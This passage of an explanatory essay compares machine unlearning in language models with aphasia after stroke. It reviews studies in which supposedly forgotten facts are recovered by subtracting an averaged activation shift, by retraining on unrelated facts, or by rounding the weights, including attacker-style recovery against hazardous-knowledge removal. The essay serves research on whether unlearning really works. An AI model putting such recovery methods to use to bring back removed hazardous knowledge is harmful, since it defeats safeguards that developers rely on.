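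| Route | In optic aphasia, a stroke cuts connections between sight and names | On a day when she speaks Arabic, A.D. cannot name pictures in French |

McGuire and Plaut damaged a route in an artificial network by removing connections between vision and meaning. Refusal training in Ye and colleagues' experiment seems to have suppressed a route instead, since the model refused open questions about a person but still chose the right answers from a list.

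Comparing routes helps to show whether the stored knowledge or a route to it has failed, but not whether the cause is damage or suppression. If a patient can name an object by touch but not by sight, the knowledge has probably survived, but the route from sight may be either cut or blocked. If every route fails, the knowledge may be gone, or something may be blocking all of them. To find out, researchers have to change something without supplying the answer and see whether the answer comes back. Doctors can mostly only wait for this to happen in a patient, whereas researchers can intervene directly in a model.

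Damage and suppression can also occur together. A.D.'s accident injured her brain, but Sajid and colleagues argue from her pattern of recovery that neither language was destroyed or isolated. If they are right, damage to her control of language suppressed words that were still intact.

### One correction for many facts

Xiang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that unlearning suppresses facts. They asked a model the same questions before and after unlearning and compared its internal activity layer by layer. The activity changed little in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, though somewhat more in Chinese. It diverged sharply only in the later layers, where the model turns what it has retrieved into words.

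They then tried to undo the change. They made another copy of the model unlearn authors it was supposed to remember. They gave the same English questions to this copy and to the model from before unlearning, and averaged the difference in activity at each layer. Averaging should largely cancel out the content of individual questions and leave the general effect of unlearning. They subtracted this average from the original unlearned model's activity while it answered questions about the authors it was supposed to have forgotten.

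This correction restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. Although it was derived from English questions, it also worked in the other four languages. A correction derived from Chinese questions gave recovery scores in Qwen from 38% in Russian to 68% in English. The method also worked on Gemma after gradient ascent and NPO, with scores between 42% and 81%.

The correction pushes the model's activity in the same direction for every question, and it comes from facts about other people, so it can't contain one forgotten author's birthplace and another's prizes. If unlearning had destroyed those facts, a uniform push could hardly bring back many different answers. The correction also leaves the weights unchanged, so it doesn't teach the model anything.

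The percentages are best cases, however. To find the most an attacker could recover, Xiang and colleagues chose the strength of the correction by testing it on the forgotten facts themselves. Random corrections of the same size also helped slightly, perhaps because noise weakens the suppression. They also acknowledge that similar activity in the early layers does not prove that the model is still retrieving the fact there.

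They also found that unlearning did not return the model's activity to its state before the lessons, and took this as another sign that the facts were still there. This evidence is weaker because the lessons also covered 198 other authors whom the model was supposed to remember. A model taught only about those 198 would be a better comparison.

The half that Qwen did not recover remains unexplained. Unlearning may have destroyed it, or the correction may have been too crude to restore it. The facts were also added recently and made up only 1% of the lessons, so the result may not apply to everything a model learned in its original training.

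Other work suggests how the suppression might arise. According to *Erase or Hide?* (2025), unlearning can repurpose some of a network's units to suppress knowledge without removing it. *SoK* cites a finding that unlearning by fine-tuning mainly changes how strongly the last layers contribute to the output. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, cite work in which merely storing a model's weights less precisely brought unlearned knowledge back. Rounding the weights cannot add knowledge, so it must still have been in the model.

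### How quickly unlearned facts return

Researchers more often look for surviving knowledge by briefly retraining the model. The simplest way is to train it on the forget set again and see how fast its scores rise. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports this test on Llama 2, using the fictional authors in the TOFU dataset. After gradient ascent, NPO or training to say "I don't know", the model recovered rapidly. The paper's own method slowed the recovery, but not to the pace of a model that had never been trained on the facts. The method in *BLADE* (2026) leaked almost nothing in one test, but retraining with a single pass through the forget set weakened its effect.

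This test supplies the answers, so even a model that had never known them would learn them. The speed of recovery therefore means little unless it is compared with how quickly such a model learns them.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by retraining on different facts. They began with a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has unlearned whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the information is really gone, the weights should look no different from how they would have looked had the other year been correct. In symbols,

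*I*(*U*(θ); *Y*) = 0

where *U*(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, *Y* is the correct answer and *I* measures how much one reveals about the other. Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so they estimated it with an experiment.

They collected facts that a person could not work out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and made Llama-3-8B unlearn all of them. They then retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the rest. Retraining on the year of one event does not reveal the year of another, so any improvement on the remaining facts should come from knowledge the model still had. They calculated

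recovery rate = (score of the unlearned model after retraining) / (score of the original model after the same retraining)

The rate was at least 88% for every method that did little harm to other knowledge, when the facts came from the model's original training. The researchers used ordinary text for unlearning but multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so the facts had become hard to reach in more than one form. This is the closest example in a language model of a store that is suppressed but largely intact.

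The recovery rate slightly overstates recovery because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scored 70% on questions with four choices. A model that knew nothing would score about 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 36%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, but subtracting 25 points from both scores to correct for guessing lowers the share recovered to 81%.

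Deeb and Roger also suggest that tests on recently taught facts make unlearning look more thorough than it is for facts from the original training. If so, experiments with invented authors may underestimate how much survives when a developer tries to remove real knowledge.

Retraining a model on data that contains none of the forgotten answers can still bring them back. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) describes experiments that retrained image-recognition models only on the material to be kept. This restored forgotten knowledge after most unlearning methods, but a model that had never seen the forgotten material did not gain that knowledge from the same retraining. The paper argues that an unlearned model should always be compared with a never-taught model retrained in the same way. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* sets the same ideal for language models.

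The comparison matters because models can do surprisingly well on questions about facts they were never taught. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model taught about only the other TOFU authors still answered a considerable share of the questions about the missing ones, including some that seemed hard to guess. Some recovery methods are also too powerful. *SoK* warns that adding specially optimised numbers to a model's input can make it produce facts it has never seen.

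*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for the quick recovery. A model's activity varies much more along some directions than along others. Unlearning mainly changes the directions with the most variation and leaves the rest mostly as they were, and retraining easily reverses those changes. When the researchers made unlearning also act on the directions with less variation, retraining restored less of the knowledge.

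Recovery after retraining is good evidence that the store has survived, but weaker evidence of suppression than Xiang and colleagues' correction. Retraining changes the weights, so it might either remove a block or build a new path around a broken one. Speech therapists face the same ambiguity when a patient regains words she did not practise in therapy.

### Models that never learned the content

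In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compare removing a whole subject, medicine, from the training data with unlearning it afterwards. They trained models of up to 1.8 billion weights from scratch, either dropping whole medical documents or replacing individual medical words and phrases with a blank marker. They also trained a model on all the data and then used RMU, the method that scrambles internal representations, to make it unlearn medicine.

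They then trained all the models on medical text until they predicted it as well as an ordinary model does. The unlearned model at first predicted it much worse than the models that had never learned medicine, but it improved steeply almost at once, while the others improved gradually. At the largest size, the model that had seen blanks needed 13 times as much text as the unlearned model, but the one trained without medical documents needed only 1.5 times as much.

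After RMU, the model started out worse than one with no medical knowledge but then overtook it, so it had evidently retained some medical knowledge. RMU had disrupted how the model processed medical text, and a little training undid much of that disruption.

The small advantage over document filtering is less impressive, because documents on other subjects also contain medical words and phrases. The model trained without medical documents had probably learned some medicine from them, so it only approximates a model never trained on the content.

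Retraining can also undo filtering. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models trained on filtered text resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected by later training. The paper notes that this is still a fairly small amount of retraining, and that finding good text for it might be harder than covering its cost.

Slow relearning does not always mean that knowledge is absent. *DETER* (2026) tested models whose original training combined filtering out a subject with training to resist learning it. By its measure, this more than doubled the difficulty of training the subject back in, compared with either filtering alone or RMU. Filtering had already kept the content out, so the extra difficulty must come from something other than missing knowledge. A model could therefore relearn slowly because it lacks the knowledge or because its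 developers made it hard to train, which makes slow relearning weaker evidence of missing knowledge than fast relearning is of retained knowledge.

### When unlearning does destroy something

Unlearning can also damage a model beyond repair. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used gradient ascent to make Yi-6B, a six-billion-weight model, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code over 100 successive requests. They then retrained it on the texts it was supposed to forget. The table shows its accuracy on those texts and on the texts it was supposed to keep, for gentle, moderate and strong weight changes per request.

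| Changes | Texts | Before | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | To forget | 78.9 | 16.8 | 80.8 |
| Gentle | To keep | 65.5 | 14.4 | 65.2 |
| Moderate | To forget | 78.9 | 9.1 | 80.0 |
| Moderate | To keep | 65.5 | 6.2 | 65.0 |
| Strong | To forget | 78.9 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Strong | To keep | 65.5 | 0.0 | 1.8 |

After gentle or moderate unlearning, retraining also restored the model's accuracy on the texts to be kept, even though the retraining data did not include them, so the model can't have relearned them from scratch. Unlearning must have disrupted something that all its answers depended on while leaving most of the content in place.

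After strong changes, the same retraining had almost no effect. This is the clearest example of destruction in these experiments, but we can infer little from it about the particular texts, because the model could no longer do anything else either. It may even have lost the ability to learn from the retraining.

The three models had similar scores after unlearning, but their internal activity had shifted by different amounts. On the measure used by Xu and colleagues, the shift was about 10 units after gentle changes, 12 after moderate ones and 133 after strong ones. Retraining removed most of the two smaller shifts but only reduced the largest to about 105.

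Developers want to remove the chosen content permanently and lose nothing else. Xu and colleagues found one method that seemed to come close. It lowered accuracy from 78.9 to 27.8 on the texts to be forgotten and from 65.5 to 51.4 on the others. Retraining on unrelated text then raised accuracy on the texts to be forgotten only to 31.5. But this test was easier to pass because the retraining included none of those texts. In their main experiments, retraining on a tenth of them was enough to restore performance. The 14-point loss on the other texts is also not negligible.

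Ataee and Triantafillou also found that unlearning methods with similar forgetting scores can change a model in very different ways. They measured how strongly a small adjustment to each weight would affect the model's predictions on a set of texts, before and after unlearning. Some of the 12 methods hardly changed this sensitivity. Others changed it mainly for the target material, some changed it at least as much for related material, and some changed it for text in general.

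For example, they used RMU on Llama-3.1-8B to remove hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security. The sensitivity changed by 7.1% for hazardous texts, 6.0% for harmless texts in the same fields and only 0.2% for general text. The change was therefore confined to these fields, but it was almost as large for harmless texts as for hazardous ones. The same method could also produce a different pattern in another model or on another benchmark. "Unlearning" therefore does not refer to a single kind of injury, and a change in sensitivity does not prove that any knowledge was lost.

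### Lesions made on purpose

Removing connections from the small networks of 1997 reproduced some symptoms of brain damage. Researchers have since damaged full-sized vision-language models in a similar way. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) used LLaVA 1.6, whose language part has 13 billion weights in 40 layers. They disrupted one of these layers at a time and left the image encoder intact.

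In that layer they chose between 10% and 100% of the units and multiplied each affected weight by 1 + ε, where ε is a random number with an average of zero. The noise was strong enough to reverse the sign of roughly a fifth to a third of the weights. It removed no weights, but the affected ones no longer worked as they had after training. The researchers also cite studies in which disabling specialised parts of language models produced the broad profiles of two types of aphasia.

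They tested 4,000 combinations of layer, proportion and noise on pictures that the model had named correctly before the damage. They compared its mistakes with those of 278 people with aphasia after a stroke on the left side of the brain. Someone shown a butterfly might say "moth", which is related in meaning, "buttercup", which sounds similar, or "flitterfly", which is not a word.

For 97.8% of the patients, at least one combination matched the frequencies of six or more of the seven types of response, including correct answers, and for 79.5%, one matched all seven. Having 4,000 combinations to choose from makes a good match less surprising, but comparisons with random profiles suggested that chance alone could not explain the results.

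The main exception was real words that resemble the right one only in sound. Patients gave about 20 of these in 175 trials on average, compared with 7 words related only in meaning, but the damaged model produced sound-related words much less often.

Two systems could make the same number of mistakes on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) therefore checked whether pictures that were hard for the damaged model were also hard for 88 patients. The correlations were between 0.32 and 0.50 for six types of response, including correct answers and errors of meaning. They were only 0.11 for similar-sounding words and 0.08 for made-up words that sound nothing like the right one, and neither was statistically significant.

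They explain this by LLaVA's lack of a step for assembling a word's sounds. In people, this step follows the choice of a word, and damage to it can turn "cat" into "mat". LLaVA produces pieces of written text instead. The explanation is plausible, and they present the result as a prediction from the model's design. But the earlier study had already found too few similar-sounding words, so only the result for made-up words was new. The positive correlations are also modest, and may arise partly because some pictures would be difficult for any damaged system.

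Damage to the language part of LLaVA probably resembles anomia more than optic aphasia. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask the damaged model to name things from written descriptions, as clinicians do with patients. These studies used only pictures, so they do not show whether the loss was limited to one route.

The mistakes of an unlearned model look quite different:

| Who or what is tested | Typical mistakes |
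|---|---|
| Patients with optic aphasia | Names of related things, repetitions of earlier answers |
| Other patients with aphasia after a stroke | No answer, similar-sounding words, made-up words, related words |
| LLaVA with a damaged layer | No answer, related or unrelated words, made-up words |
| Unlearned language models | Refusals, false facts, nonsense, the right answer in the wrong language |

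The comparison is loose because the first three groups named pictures, while most unlearned models answered questions about facts. Even so, much of the difference comes from the training, since a trained refusal mostly reflects the replies the developers chose, whereas AA's "pencil sharpener of the past" showed something about how she finds words.

### How a stroke differs from unlearning

A stroke damages whatever depends on a particular artery, which is why patients with optic aphasia so often have trouble reading too. Unlearning follows a list of examples, so it can target a model's knowledge of two authors among 200, which no stroke could do. Even the patient J.B.R., whose loss was unusually selective, lost knowledge of living things in general.

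Skow and colleagues also compared how learning and unlearning spread between languages. They ranked languages by how much the model's answers in each improved after it learned the facts in one language, and then by how much they worsened after unlearning in that same language. When only the question was in another language, the two rankings were nearly the same, with typical correlations of 0.86 to 0.99. When the answer was in another language too, they agreed less well, at 0.35 to 0.90. Some agreement is automatic, because both calculations use the same score after learning. But the results suggest that unlearning spreads between languages in largely the same way as the facts did.

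Unlearning also harms abilities it was not meant to remove. RMU, for example, makes models worse at harmless biology. But this harm affects subjects related to the target, whereas a stroke damages adjacent brain tissue.

A stroke also removes tissue, while unlearning leaves a model with the same number of weights and only changes their values. Someone who knew the changes could subtract them and get the old model back, but no surgeon could restore AA's splenium. Yet small changes can have large effects, and Yi-6B shows that enough of them can be as destructive as a lesion for practical purposes. A stroke can also do more than remove tissue. In Humphreys and colleagues' simulation of visual apraxia, a damaged path disrupted a healthy one by sending it noise.

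After an injury, the brain changes on its own. Swelling goes down, healthy tissue may take over some functions, and patients practise and find ways around their difficulties. Sajid and colleagues cite studies in which therapy in one language strengthened the connections between control areas and that language's network, and weakened the connections to the untreated language's network. KD was tested nine years after his stroke, so his results reflect both the injury and the changes since.

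An unlearned model does not recover on its own, because its weights stay the same until someone changes them. This makes it easier to study, but it also means that some clinical signs of access failure, such as failing on different items from day to day, are no longer useful. A model that always picks the most probable word will fail on the same questions every time, even if a simple correction would restore all the answers. If it picks words at random according to their probabilities, its answers will vary, but because of the random choice and not because the model has recovered.

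The last difference is that researchers can keep an untouched copy of a model, while clinicians have no copy of a patient from before her stroke. Researchers can apply five methods to five identical copies, and repeat a test without the earlier run affecting the result. Xiang and colleagues' correction depended on having more than one copy, because they had to compare the activity of two versions of the same model.

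This advantage has limits. The original copy shows what the model used to know, but not how it would behave had it never learned the content. To find that out, researchers need a model trained without the content. Training one is affordable when the content concerns 200 invented authors, but hardly ever for a large commercial model. Outside researchers may not even get the original, because a developer who releases an unlearned model will usually want to keep the earlier version private.

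### Is A.D. a better comparison?

In several ways, A.D. resembles an unlearned model more closely than patients with optic aphasia do. Her French was intact even on her Arabic days, but something kept her from using it when she tried. Likewise, a model trained in English to say "I'm not sure" may still give the answer in Chinese, or in English after a correction to its activity.

The resemblance is even closer if Green is right that her French words lost out to competing Arabic words, because DPO similarly makes a refusal compete with the correct answer.

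The competition arises differently, however. In Green's account, an injury weakened A.D.'s control, so she suppressed one language too little and a competing word she already knew prevailed. In the model, training strengthened the refusal until it prevailed, which added a new suppression of particular answers. More control would have helped A.D., but it is not clear what the equivalent would be for a model that is doing exactly what its developers trained it to do.

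A.D.'s loss also covered nearly everything she wanted to say in the affected language and, as far as anyone tested, did not affect what she knew about the world. After unlearning in English, the model still writes fluent English about everything except the chosen facts. A closer human equivalent would be a bilingual woman who could discuss any subject in French except two authors, but could still discuss them freely in Arabic. None of the patients described here had a loss like that.

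Finally, A.D.'s French came back without anyone intervening, which was evidence that the knowledge had survived. Researchers get no such evidence from an unlearned model, so they have to look for surviving knowledge by changing the question, the model's activity or its weights. If they find none, the model may have lost the fact, or they may not have tried the right change.
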